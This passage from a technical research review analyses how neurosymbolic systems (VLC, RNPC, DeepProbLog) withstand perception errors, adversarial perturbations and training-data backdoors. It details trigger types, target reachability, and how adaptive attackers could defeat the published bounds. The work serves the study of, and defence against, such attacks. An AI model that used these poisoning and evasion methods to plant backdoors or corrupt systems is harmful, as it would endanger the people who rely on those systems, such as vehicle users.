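Chen and colleagues measured how perception errors affect answers when the rules are exact. Their system, VLC, uses a vision-language model to read the concepts in an image. A circuit compiled from the rules then computes the answer. The three main tasks are adding two handwritten numbers, applying XOR (exclusive or) to a row of binary digits, and deciding whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

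Averaged over these tasks, VLC answered 68.19% of questions correctly on the versions with seven digits or objects, compared with 39.50% for the same vision-language model answering directly. A copy of the model trained to answer directly on the versions with three digits or objects beat VLC on those versions, but on the larger ones it reached only 1.35% in addition, 51.95% in exclusive or and 57.76% in the shape task. The comparison shows that exact rules help when images become more crowded, but it involves no attacker.

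To isolate the effect of perception errors, Chen and colleagues replaced the vision-language model's output with the true concepts, flipped each concept independently with probability p, and passed the result to the circuit. They repeated this five times at each noise level for the three-digit and three-object versions of the tasks and for the driving task. Without noise, every answer was correct. As p rose, answer accuracy fell along with concept accuracy, but never below it.

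That floor exists because concept accuracy here is the share of images in which every concept is right, and the rules, being exact, give the right answer for all of those images. Images with at least one wrong concept can only add to the total, which they do when the rule absorbs the errors or the errors cancel out. How often that happens differs greatly between rules, as the results for the actual vision-language model show. The last column follows from the two before it.

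| Task with seven digits or objects | All concepts right | Answer right | Answer right among images with a misread concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 52.06% | 52.06% | 0% |
| Exclusive or | 48.76% | 60.31% | 23% |
| Same shape, same colour | 62.43% | 92.21% | 79% |

In the addition task, errors cancel only if a mistake in one number offsets a mistake in the other. In the exclusive-or task, any even number of misread digits leaves the answer unchanged. The shape task is the most tolerant of errors. Its answer is "no" if any two objects of the same shape differ in colour, so when an image has several such pairs, the model can misread one and still answer correctly.

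These figures describe random errors. If each of three binary digits is flipped with probability 0.1, their exclusive or is correct 75.6% of the time, because there are no flips 72.9% of the time and exactly two flips 2.7% of the time. An attacker who can flip one digit in each image can make every answer wrong, even though two thirds of the digits are still correct. The floor that Chen and colleagues found is then zero, because no image has all its concepts right.

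Even the shape task offers little protection to some images. Seven objects with three possible shapes must include at least two of the same shape. If the correct answer is "yes", an attacker can make it "no" by changing the perceived colour of just one of those two objects. If the correct answer is "no" because many pairs differ in colour, most errors leave the answer unchanged, and the attacker has to change several objects to make it "yes".

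## Decision margins in the network and in the rules

Two images can lead to the same answer under the same rules but differ in how many errors it would take to change that answer. The decision margin is the smallest change that would flip the decision. In a neurosymbolic system, one can measure this change in pixels, output probabilities or concepts, and a decision with a large margin by one measure may have a small margin by another.

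### Pixels, probabilities and concepts

The input margin is the smallest change to the image that flips a decision. Each concept has one, and so does the final answer. Suppose the network computes a score for a concept and reports the concept as true if the score is positive. A quick estimate of the concept's input margin is

input margin ≈ |score| / length of the score's gradient

The length of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the pixels change, so the score divided by this length is roughly the distance to the point where the concept flips. A concept with a score of 4 and a gradient of length 40 is about 0.1 away from flipping. A concept with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 5 is about 0.4 away, although the logistic function gives it the lower probability, 0.88 instead of 0.98. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability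 of Multi-label Classifiers*, use this ratio to find the labels that an attacker can flip with the smallest change to the input.

The probability margin is the gap between the two most probable outputs. In digit addition, the system gave the sum 8 a probability of 0.44 and the sum 9 a probability of 0.21, so the gap is 0.23. If an attack moves a share t of the total probability, the leading answer can lose at most t and its rival can gain at most t. The answer can therefore change only if

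t ≥ gap / 2 = 0.115

Chen and Zhao proved that fixed rules cannot enlarge the total change in probability, so the attack must also move at least 0.115 of the probability over the digits. It may have to move more. An attacker who only shifts probability from 5 to 6 in the second image has to move about 0.164 before a sum of 9 becomes more likely than 8, because some of the shifted probability goes to other sums.

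Converting this gap into an input margin, measured in pixel changes, requires a bound on how fast the probabilities can change with the input. If a perturbation of size ε moves at most L · ε of the probability, the input margin is at least gap / (2L). When L is large, the input margin can be tiny even if the gap is large, so a small perturbation can still change a confident answer.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, use a method that doesn't require L. The system classifies many noisy copies of the input and gives the most frequent answer. If the winner appears with frequency p_A and the runner-up with frequency p_B, no perturbation shorter than R can change that answer:

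R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 give R = 1.28σ, while 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.39σ. The formula uses frequencies under noise, which can differ greatly from the network's confidence for a single image. Zhang and colleagues add the noise to an image generator's input code, so their R is a distance between codes rather than between pixels.

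The concept margin is the number of concepts that must flip before the output changes. If the network passes plain yes-or-no concepts to the rules, an attacker who must flip k concepts needs a perturbation at least as large as the k-th smallest input margin, because a perturbation must be at least as large as the input margin of every concept it flips. Suppose nine concepts have input margins of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. A perturbation of 0.01 may change a decision that depends on one flip, but a decision that needs five flips is safe from any perturbation below 0.05. If all nine concepts have an input margin of 0.03, however, the lower bound is 0.03 in both cases.

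### Three rules over nine concepts

How much a single concept matters also depends on the probabilities of the other concepts. Let p_i be the probability that the network gives to a yes-or-no concept c_i. If the concepts are independent, the probability of an output y is

P(y) = p_i · P(y | c_i = 1) + (1 − p_i) · P(y | c_i = 0)

Neither of the conditional probabilities depends on p_i, so the rate at which the output responds to this concept is

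∂P(y)/∂p_i = P(y | c_i = 1) − P(y | c_i = 0)

Under the braking rule, the vehicle always brakes if the light is red. If the light is not red, it brakes with a probability equal to the probability that a car is in front. The sensitivity of braking to the red light is therefore 1 minus the probability of a car. If the network assigns the car a probability of 0.90, the sensitivity is 0.1, and an attack that lowers the probability of a red light from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the probability of braking only from 0.995 to 0.905. If the probability of a car is 0, the sensitivity is 1, and the same attack lowers the probability of braking from 0.95 to 0.05.

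Suppose that nine concepts are all true and that the network classifies each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. One rule is satisfied if all nine concepts hold, another if an odd number hold (parity), and a third if most hold.

| Rule | Answer right under random errors | Sensitivity to one concept | Flips needed if all nine are true | Flips needed if five are true |
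|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine hold | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1 | 4 |
| Parity | 0.69 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.99997 | 0.0004 | 5 | 1 |

The rule "all nine hold" gives the right answer only if the network makes no error, which has probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63. Parity does slightly better because an even number of errors cancels out. The majority rule fails only if the network misclassifies at least five concepts, which happens about three times in 100,000. These differences come from the rules, not the software that runs them. Chen and colleagues obtained nearly identical accuracy on their tasks with a compiled circuit and with ordinary Python code.

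A test with random errors would rate parity as more robust than "all nine hold", but an attacker can break either rule with one flip. The test would also make the majority rule look almost perfect, although an attacker who can flip five concepts will always defeat it. The majority rule's sensitivity of 0.0004 is also misleading, because it applies only at the current probabilities. Once the attacker has flipped four concepts, the answer is right only if all five remaining concepts hold, and the sensitivity to each of them is 0.95⁴ = 0.81.

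The last column of the table shows that the concept margin also depends on the scene. When five concepts are true and four are false, an attacker can change the majority by flipping one true concept. To change the answer to "do all nine hold?" from "no" to "yes" in the same scene, the attacker would have to flip all four false concepts.

### Concept patterns as an error-correcting code

Engineers who send data over a noisy line face a similar problem. They send each message as a pattern of bits, choose patterns that differ in many places, and decode whatever arrives as the nearest permitted pattern. Dietterich and Bakiri applied this idea to classification in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995). They gave each class its own pattern of bits and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each bit.

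The number of places in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. If the minimum distance between the patterns of different classes is d, the nearest pattern is still the right one after as many as

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

errors, where the brackets mean rounding down. This number is the radius. With d = 3, for instance, one error leaves the result one step from the correct pattern and at least two steps from every other, so r = 1. After two errors, a wrong pattern may be nearer.

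In digit addition, by contrast, changing one digit always changes the sum, so d = 1 and r = 0. If every pair of digits can occur, no decoding method can correct a misread digit, because the misread pair is also valid.

Human-readable concepts often have this weakness. Dietterich and Bakiri describe a six-bit code for handwritten digits whose bits stand for features such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". The patterns for 4 and 5 differ only in whether the digit has a curve open to the left. Dietterich and Bakiri explain that designers often add a feature just to tell two classes apart, so those classes differ only in that feature. Their own 15-bit code for the ten digits has d = 7 and corrects three errors, but its bits have no such everyday meaning.

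Adding more concepts does not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues tested a task with ten classes of images and flipped concepts at random inside the image generator. With 27 concepts and the largest number of flips, a concept-based model changed its answer for 9.29% of images, slightly less often than an ordinary classifier (9.42%). With 36 concepts, it did so for 3.11%, slightly more often than the ordinary classifier (2.65%). They suggest that extra concepts can absorb errors when redundant but add instability when correlated. They also found that the size of the change in the model's own concept values explained changed answers better than the number of flipped concepts did. Counting flips gives every concept equal weight, although some matter more than others to a trained model.

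A large minimum distance also helps only if the symbolic layer uses it. Suppose the nine concepts from the table are always either all true or all false. The two patterns then differ in all nine concepts, a distance of nine, and the majority rule, which picks the nearer pattern, tolerates four errors. The parity rule also gives the right answer for both patterns, but a single error still changes its answer.

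### How RNPC uses the distance between classes

Chen and Zhao's robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) uses this distance. It has the same trained attribute network and the same circuit as their ordinary neural probabilistic circuit, and differs only in how it combines them. The ordinary version considers every combination of attributes separately and uses the circuit to infer a class from each one. RNPC first groups the combinations by class.

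To form the groups, Chen and Zhao take the combinations of attributes that occur in the data with at least a chosen frequency and assign each to its most probable class, which gives a set V_z for each class z. They then compute the minimum distance d between the sets of different classes and the radius r. The neighbourhood N_z contains V_z and all rarer combinations that differ from some member of V_z in at most r attributes. Two neighbourhoods cannot overlap, because a combination within r attributes of two sets would put those sets at most 2r attributes apart, which is less than d.

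For an image x, RNPC gives each class y the score

score(y|x) = Σ_z P(a in N_z | x) · Σ_{a in V_z} P(y|a)

and divides the scores by their total to obtain probabilities. The first factor is the probability that the attributes lie anywhere in the neighbourhood of class z. The second comes from the circuit, which RNPC consults only about the common combinations in V_z. Chen and Zhao call this class-wise integration.

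The paper's example is a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. An attack on the colour moves probability to the combination blue, circle and slash. The circuit may give "no entry" a very low probability for that combination, so the ordinary version can change its answer. RNPC still counts the combination towards "no entry" because it differs from the real sign in only one attribute.

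Suppose the only other sign is a one-way sign, a blue square with an arrow, so d = 3 and r = 1. Suppose also that the attack raises the probability of blue to 0.9 and that the circuit gives "no entry" a probability of 0.2 for a blue circle with a slash. The ordinary version then gives "no entry" a probability of 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28 and predicts "one way". In RNPC, the red and blue circles both belong to the neighbourhood of "no entry", which keeps a probability of 1. If the attacker also raises the probability of a square to 0.9, the most likely combination is a blue square with a slash, which is closer to the one-way sign. The probability of "no entry" then drops to 0.19, and RNPC also predicts "one way".

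### What the comparison theorem proves

Chen and Zhao give a theorem comparing RNPC with the ordinary circuit. It assumes that the attributes are independent given the image, and that the attribute network is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, which here means that no perturbation within the budget can change the average probability of any attribute value by more than a factor of e^η, where η is a fixed number. With K attributes, the probability of a whole combination can then change by at most a factor of e^(Kη). The theorem bounds the change in RNPC's output by α = e^(Kη) − 1, and the change in the ordinary circuit's attribute distribution by α · M/2, where M is the number of possible combinations. For five digits, M is 100,000, so the second bound is 50,000 times the first.

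Chen and Zhao take this as evidence that RNPC is much more robust. But the theorem compares two upper limits, and the one for the ordinary circuit is far higher than the assumptions require. The following short derivation is original and does not appear in their paper. If P and Q are the probabilities of the combinations before and after the attack, the privacy assumption gives

|P(a) − Q(a)| ≤ α · P(a) for every combination a

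The probabilities P(a) add up to 1, so the total variation distance between P and Q is at most α/2. The ordinary circuit's limit is therefore lower than RNPC's. Chen and Zhao present a case in which both their limits hold exactly, but the attack in that case gives positive probability to combinations that had none, which violates the privacy assumption.

The theorem thus doesn't establish an advantage for RNPC. A simpler result in the same paper supports the design better, showing that RNPC's output does not change if an attack moves probability only within neighbourhoods. Experiments are needed to test whether real attacks stay within those limits.

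### Results on data with built-in distance

Chen and Zhao tested both versions on four data sets. They attacked one attribute at a time with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. The largest change allowed to any pixel was 0.11 for digits and traffic signs and 0.05 for faces.

| Data set | Attributes | d | r | Clean accuracy, ordinary circuit | Clean accuracy, RNPC | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
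| Sum of three digits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% | RNPC clearly better |
| Sum of five digits | 5 | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% | below 40% and above 80% at the largest budget |
| Synthetic faces | 8 | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% | nearly equal, both high |
| Traffic signs | 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% | similar |

On five digits, RNPC also stayed above 80% under an attack with perturbations of Euclidean length at most 11, while the ordinary circuit fell below 60%.

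The distances in the table are artificial. To obtain d = 5, Chen and Zhao allowed only ten of the 100,000 combinations of five digits, such as 63746 and 09531. No two of the ten have the same digit in the same position, so any one digit that the network reads correctly identifies the whole combination. RNPC's neighbourhoods contain the combinations that match a permitted one in at least three of the five positions, so RNPC in effect takes a majority vote. Although the task is called addition, a system that stores the ten combinations does not need to add the digits.

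The full set of German traffic signs has d = 1 and therefore r = 0. To reach d = 3, Chen and Zhao selected some of the signs and merged them into four classes, one of which contains all the speed limits from 20 to 120. These changes let the system tolerate a misread attribute, but they also remove the distinction between a limit of 30 and a limit of 120, which a vehicle would need in order to obey the limit.

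### The price in clean accuracy

Treating unusual combinations as errors can also cause mistakes. If a rare but genuine sign differs from a common one in a single attribute, RNPC may classify it as the common sign, even when the network has identified every attribute correctly. Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on how far the best possible RNPC can be from the true class probabilities. The limit depends on the data and on how the attribute combinations divide into classes, so better training of the networks cannot remove this error. The table shows almost no loss of this kind, but these data sets were built so that the common combinations were far apart.

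Chen and Zhao also varied the radius on the five-digit task. As they raised it from 0 to 4, clean accuracy stayed almost perfect, but the gap between the two highest scores shrank, which narrowed the probability margin. Accuracy under attack was highest at r = 2, the value the formula gives. RNPC did better than the other models even at r = 0, where it uses only the ten permitted combinations. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from ruling out the other 99,990.

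At r = 5, every neighbourhood contains every combination, and the image no longer influences the answer. Three of the ten combinations add up to 26, and no other sum has as many, so 26 always scores highest. Accuracy was 29.9% both with and without the attack. This version is perfectly robust by Chen and Zhao's measure, since no perturbation can change its output.

### When one perturbation flips several concepts

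The radius is measured in misread concepts, but the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. A system with r = 2 is much harder to attack than one with r = 0 only if flipping three concepts takes a much larger perturbation than flipping one. Chen and Zhao tested this by attacking one digit, then two, and so on up to every digit in the image, always with a budget of 0.11 per pixel.

Every model became less accurate as more digits were attacked, even though the budget stayed the same. RNPC remained the most accurate throughout, but its lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded the radius. Within the radius, its accuracy was up to 45% higher than that of the next best model when one of three digits was attacked, and 37% higher when two of five were. Chen and Zhao conclude that disturbing several attributes moderately can do more harm than disturbing one heavily.

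The per-pixel budget helps to explain this. The five digits occupy different parts of the image, so an attacker who changes the pixels of one digit by 0.11 can do the same to the other four without exceeding the limit. Under a limit on Euclidean length, additional flips do require a larger perturbation, but the length grows more slowly than the number of flips. If flipping each digit takes a perturbation of length m, flipping three in separate regions takes √3 · m, about 1.7 times as much.

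Concepts that depend on the same pixels or internal features can be even easier to flip, because one change may flip them all. Dietterich and Bakiri warned that error correction works only if the errors in different bits are fairly independent. In the nine-concept example, if the network still reads each concept correctly with probability 0.95 but always gets all nine right or all nine wrong, each of the three rules gives the right answer with probability 0.95. The majority rule's failure rate then rises from about 0.003% to 5%, although each concept is as reliable as before.

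Similarly, an attack on one attribute of the traffic signs also impaired recognition of the others. The radius there is 1, so RNPC can tolerate only one misread attribute, and it did about as well as the ordinary circuit. Training on attacked images reduced this spread and made both circuits more robust. Even with five digits, RNPC lost some accuracy when the attack targeted only one. The other four should have been enough for the vote, so the attack probably disturbed some of them too.

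Increasing the distance d between attribute patterns may not make a system more robust. Chen and Zhao note that a designer can raise d by repeating an attribute, so that the patterns (0, 0) and (0, 1) become (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). They call this approach naive and suggest adding new attributes instead, which would require more labelled data. If both copies of an attribute come from the same network output, any change to the input that flips one also flips the other, so the attack is no harder. Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, therefore design codes to maximise both the distance between classes and the difference between the individual classifiers' tasks, which makes the classifiers less alike.

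Attackers can also adapt to such a code. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a defence that combined well-separated patterns with an ensemble of networks. The paper reports that the defence's designers had tested it with standard white-box attacks, and that other researchers later reduced its robustness significantly by changing the quantity that projected gradient descent maximises. Chen and Zhao's attacks likewise aim to make the attribute network wrong, rather than targeting RNPC's final score. If three misread digits point towards three different combinations, no wrong combination wins the vote. But an attacker who knew the ten permitted combinations could push three digits towards the same wrong one.

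A designer therefore needs to know how many concepts a single perturbation within the budget can flip on a given image. Yang and colleagues define this number for classifiers that assign several labels at once. If it is smaller than the concept margin, the decision is safe. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Yang and colleagues instead search step by step, each time adding a label that seems easy to flip. On four data sets, this search flipped significantly more labels than choosing them at random. The paper notes that an attack on one label tends to push strongly correlated labels in the same direction, which makes the next flip easier. Such a search can show that a decision is unsafe but cannot prove one safe, because finding three flips does not rule out a perturbation that causes four.

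## Which wrong answers the rules still permit

In the version of digit addition that adds one image to a plain number, the rules limit the result even if an attacker can make the network misread the image as any digit. If the number is 8, the sum must lie between 8 and 17, so the attacker cannot produce a 3. But nine of the ten sums in that range are wrong, and the attacker can produce any of them.

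Corallo and colleagues measured how much this limit protects against backdoors. They trained DeepProbLog and an ordinary neural network on the same poisoned data with the same settings. Both used the same image encoder, which turns pixels into internal features. The ordinary network picks the output from those features with a learned layer instead of DeepProbLog's concepts and rules.

### Four tasks and two measures of success

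Two of the tasks are addition and multiplication, each with one image of a digit and one number from 0 to 9. In the third, the system sees a picture of one piece of clothing, receives the name of a second, and has to name the first. The rules allow only answers that match the second item's season and cover a different part of the body. In the fourth, the system reads 21 yes-or-no concepts from a traffic scene and decides which of four actions to take: forward, stop, left and right.

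The context is the number or the second piece of clothing. The attacker cannot alter it, and the image encoder never receives it. The driving task has no context because every concept comes from the image.

Corallo and colleagues used four kinds of trigger: a small patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a faint pattern spread over the whole image (FTrojan) and a reflection (ReFool). They poisoned 10% of the training data and ran each experiment with five random seeds. With few exceptions, mostly involving FTrojan, the poisoned models were about as accurate on unmarked images as the clean models.

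The attack success rate includes only test inputs that the poisoned model gets right without the trigger. For an untargeted attack, it is the share of these inputs that the model gets wrong when the trigger is added. For a targeted attack, it is the share for which the trigger produces the target output, excluding inputs whose correct output is already the target. In the driving task, an output matches only if all four actions match.

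### Counting the contexts that lead to a target

To predict the success of a targeted attack, Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of an output. They assume that the trigger makes the network report the same concept every time, and ask how often the best such concept would produce the target:

R(y) = max_z Σ_c π(c) · 1[rules, z and c give y]

Here z is the concept the trigger forces, c is the context, and π(c) is the share of test inputs with that context. For multiplication, one can work this out by hand if all ten numbers are equally common.

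| Target product | Best digit to force | Numbers that then give the target | Reachability | Average success against DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all ten | 1.0 | 0.766 |
| 24 | 3, 4, 6 or 8 | one | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| 13 | none | none | 0 | 0.000 |

If an attacker wants the system to output a product of 0, a trigger that makes the network read one digit as 0 always works, because zero times anything is zero. A product of 24 requires 3 and 8 or 4 and 6, so whichever of these digits the trigger forces, the attack works only if the network reads the other digit as the one that completes the pair. An attacker can't produce an output of 13, because no two digits multiply to it.

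The averages in the last column include FTrojan, which failed against both models on the arithmetic tasks. Without FTrojan, the average success rate for target 0 is about 0.96. The ordinary network has no comparable protection. BadNet reached 0.807 for target 24 and 0.599 for target 13. The spread around 0.599 is so wide that the attack probably worked almost perfectly in three of the five runs and failed in the other two.

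When the task is addition, a forced digit can produce a given sum with at most one value of the other digit, so every sum has a reachability of about 0.1. For the three sums that Corallo and colleagues targeted, the attack success rate against DeepProbLog never exceeded 0.101. Against the ordinary network, it was between 0.84 and 0.999 for all attacks except FTrojan.

Computing reachability requires no training, so a defender can do it before building the system. An attacker who knows the rules can do the same, so the average success rate over targets is a poor summary of the risk. On multiplication, BadNet's success rate averaged over the five products tested was 25% against DeepProbLog and 80% against the ordinary network. But an attacker who knew the rules and could choose any target would choose a product of 0, for which the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against both models.

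### What a low success rate can hide

Judging from the paper's tables, the published success rates for targeted attacks appear to include inputs that the definition excludes, though the paper does not discuss this. FTrojan had no effect on multiplication in the untargeted test, yet its success rate for target 0 is 0.190 against both models, almost exactly the rate at which two random digits have a product of 0. A breakdown by context also lists 1,033 inputs with the number 0 for target 0, all of which the definition would exclude because their correct answer is already 0.

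This hardly affects the large differences between the models, but it matters for target 9 in the addition task, where the attack's success rate against DeepProbLog, about 0.1, is no higher than it would be if the trigger had no effect.

A low targeted success rate is also weak evidence that the answers are right. When the target sum in the addition task was 0, the attack succeeded for 96.6% of inputs with the number 0 and for none of the others. The encoder doesn't receive the number, so it must have read nearly every marked image as a 0, whatever the number was. Only about a tenth of the images show a 0, so the trigger made roughly 87% of the sums wrong, while the targeted success rate in the same breakdown was about 10%.

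### Clothes that go with everything

The clothing rules protect much less than arithmetic does. Bags and trousers suit every season, and no other class in the data covers the same part of the body, so the rules allow each to be paired with nine of the ten classes. BadNet's success rate against DeepProbLog was 0.816 for bags and 0.815 for trousers, compared with 0.588 for T-shirts and 0.567 for ankle boots. Against the ordinary network, all four rates were above 0.99.

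The rules divide the cases sharply by context. With "bag" as the target, the attack succeeded almost every time when the second item was not a bag, and never when it was. The overall success rate is closer to 0.8 than 0.9 because the second item is a bag in about 18% of the test data.

For T-shirts, the class frequencies favour the attacker. Only four classes go with T-shirts (trousers, sandals, sneakers and bags), but they account for about 60% of the contexts, and the measured success rate was close to that. A defender who assumed that all classes were equally frequent would expect a rate of 0.4, underestimating the success rate by about a third.

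### Forward, stop, and both at once

In the driving task, reachability can only be 1 or 0, because the attacker's image supplies all the concepts. Either some combination of concepts yields the target or none does. These are the success rates for BadNet:

| Target | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Stop | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| No action | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Forward and stop | 0.997 | 0.000 |

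The program derives "forward" only if there is no reason to stop, and "stop" only if there is one, so it can never derive both. The other three triggers also never produced "forward and stop", although they succeeded against the ordinary network at rates from 0.422 to 0.939.

DeepProbLog learned to predict "no action" from poisoned examples alone, because the rules permit a vehicle to do nothing. No vehicle in the clean data does nothing, yet the attack targeting that output succeeded 99.3% of the time. The clean data also has no vehicle that goes forward and stops at once, but that alone doesn't explain why the attack targeting that combination failed.

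The safety benefit is smaller than the drop from 0.997 to 0 suggests. An attacker who wants a crash has little use for a contradictory command, which a simple check in the vehicle's controls could catch. The attacker would want "forward" at a red light, and the rules gave no measurable protection against "forward".

The zero also depends on the rules being applied at the moment of prediction. Hamar's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats* (2025), tested the semantic loss, which penalises broken rules only during training. The network had to recognise 45 attributes of 20 kinds of animal, and the WaNet trigger was meant to make it report an impossible animal that had hooves and flippers and could fly. Hamar derived three sets of rules from the data. The attack remained highly successful against two of them. Only the third, which Hamar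 had filtered and partly checked by hand, clearly weakened the attack, and even against that set it became stronger again with more poisoned data.

Hamar's success rate is an average over attributes, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures above. Hamar also predicts that protection will vary with the target, since the rules don't protect an attribute that none of them mentions.

### When any wrong answer will do

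For the untargeted attacks, Corallo and colleagues gave each poisoned example the next output in the list, so a sum of 13 became 14. They counted any error as a successful attack.

| Task | BadNet, ordinary network | BadNet, DeepProbLog | WaNet, ordinary network | WaNet, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.556 | 0.864 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.833 | 0.006 |
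| Clothing | 0.997 | 0.783 | 0.983 | 0.738 |
| Driving | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.429 |

Addition loses almost all of its protection against targeted attacks because the poisoned labels fit the rules. If the image shows a 5 and the other number is 8, the poisoned label 14 is the correct sum for a 6. Reading the 5 as a 6 also gives the poisoned label when the other number is different. The encoder only has to learn to read marked digits as one higher than they are, which is possible for every digit except 9. The poisoned model's predictions did shift by one in this way.

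That may also be why WaNet worked better against DeepProbLog than against the ordinary network. DeepProbLog has to learn a shift among ten digits, while the ordinary network has to learn one among 19 sums. Corallo and colleagues do not test this explanation. The result also depends on the trigger's strength. When they doubled the warping in a separate test, the attack's success rate was between 0.85 and 0.90 against both models.

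Multiplication looks like an exception, especially with WaNet. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs, which makes a mapping that satisfies the rules harder to learn. Some arithmetic that is not in the paper makes this more specific. If poisoning changes each label to the next whole number, 5 × 8 = 40 becomes 41, and no digit times 8 gives 41. Adding 1 to a multiple of a digit gives another multiple of it only if that digit is 1. Roughly nine in ten poisoned labels are therefore impossible under the rules for multiplication, whereas roughly nine in ten are possible for addition.

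So the attack on multiplication probably failed because of the labels the attacker chose. Relabelling 40 as 48, the product a 6 would give, would have been consistent with the rules. Corallo and colleagues did not try this, so the figure of 0.006 is weak evidence that multiplication resists untargeted attacks.

In the clothing task, the rules seem to prevent some errors. The correct answer is always compatible with the second item, but the wrong answer suggested by the trigger may not be. When the rules exclude that wrong answer, the system can still choose the correct one. Even so, about three quarters of the attacks succeeded.

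### The network learns the trigger anyway

Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal features for marked and unmarked images to check whether low success rates meant that the rules had kept the network from learning the backdoor. In DeepProbLog, the marked images formed a separate cluster even when the targeted attack mostly failed. The cluster was already visible with 1% of the data poisoned, a lower share than in the ordinary network, and it became tighter and more distinct as the share rose.

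The rules therefore apply after perception has been corrupted, which matters if someone reuses the encoder. Manhaeve and colleagues claim such reuse as an advantage of DeepProbLog. An encoder that reads marked images as 0 can never produce the target product of 13 in a program that multiplies the digits. But if the same encoder later supplies digits to a program in which a 0 is harmful, the backdoor works there without further poisoning.

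A test of the final output can miss a backdoor that a test of the concepts would find. A tester who had images marked with the trigger could see the problem at once by comparing the reported digits with the real ones, but in practice the tester does not know the trigger.

### An attacker who adapts to each input

Corallo and colleagues describe reachability as a "sound, training-free and attack-agnostic upper bound" on the success rate. The bound does follow if the trigger forces one fixed concept, as they assume when they introduce it. It does not hold for every attack. An attacker who can choose a different concept for each input needs only some concept that yields the target in that context. The largest possible success rate is then

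A(y) = Σ_c π(c) · 1[some z gives y with c]

In this formula, the attacker chooses z separately for each context, rather than once for all contexts as in the formula for R. This formula and the figures in the last column below are original to this report. They assume that all ten numbers are equally common.

| Task and target | One fixed digit | Digit chosen for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
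| Addition, 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Addition, 13 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Multiplication, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0 | 0 |

For a sum of 13, the image must supply a digit equal to 13 minus the number, which is possible only for the six numbers from 4 to 9. For a sum of 9, every number from 0 to 9 has a matching digit, so the rules offer no protection against this attacker.

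The paper's breakdown by context offers a partial check. For a product of 24, the attack succeeded with four numbers, at rates of 0.137 for 3, 0.331 for 4, 0.367 for 6 and 0.144 for 8, and never with the other six. These are exactly the four numbers that the formula for A counts. A trigger that always forced the same digit would have succeeded with only one number. For a sum of 9, the attack succeeded with all ten numbers, at rates of up to 0.303. Inputs whose correct answer was already the target could explain a rate of about 0.1 for each number, but not 0.3.

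The reported triggers evidently did not produce one fixed digit for these targets, and yet the overall rate stayed near 0.1. The encoder's ignorance of the number explains this. Suppose the trigger produces each digit z with frequency q(z), whatever the number is. The success rate is then

Σ_z q(z) · Pr(the number gives y with z) ≤ R(y)

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. So for these arithmetic tasks, the bound needs less than a fixed concept. It is enough that the concept does not depend on the context. The bound fails once the attacker can see the number and pick a trigger to match.

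Backdoors with this flexibility exist for ordinary image classifiers. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, built one that lets the attacker choose any class for any image, and report success rates of 100% in several experiments. Their data sets included the handwritten digits used here. Their attacker has full access to the model during training, far more than the dishonest data supplier has. But *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that targets all 1,000 classes of a large image collection by poisoning only 0.15% of the training data. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, report success rates of up to 91.3% after poisoning 0.16% of the data with image changes that people cannot see.

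None of these three attacks had to pass through a logic program. Against DeepProbLog, the attacker would have to teach the encoder ten different misreadings while poisoning only the sums or products. The rules don't prevent this, but for the three targets where the two columns of the table differ (sums of 9 and 13 and a product of 24), no attack has yet come close to the higher figure. Corallo and colleagues mention a stronger attacker who can also poison the concept labels, which would make the attack easier. An attacker who perturbs each image separately while the system is in use can adapt without a backdoor.

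The rules still exclude 13 as an output in multiplication, and they still exclude "forward and stop". No concept yields these outputs, so an attacker cannot produce them, however well they control perception.

### Context the attacker cannot alter

In the original addition task with two images, an attacker who controls both readings can reach all 19 sums. Replacing one image with a trusted number leaves ten sums for any given number. If both digits were trusted, only the correct sum would remain. In general, the outputs open to the attacker in context c are

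reachable outputs = {y : some z gives y with c}

Trusted context fixes some of the inputs to the rules, so the attacker has fewer combinations to work with. Moving a concept from the attacker's control into the trusted context never enlarges the set of wrong answers the rules permit, and often shrinks it. Corallo and colleagues suggest future work on adding such context to tasks like driving.

This works only if the attacker can't change the context, but the context doesn't have to be secret. Secrecy helps separately, because an attacker who can't see the number can't match the trigger to it. The attack's success rate for a sum of 13 then falls from 0.6 back to 0.1.

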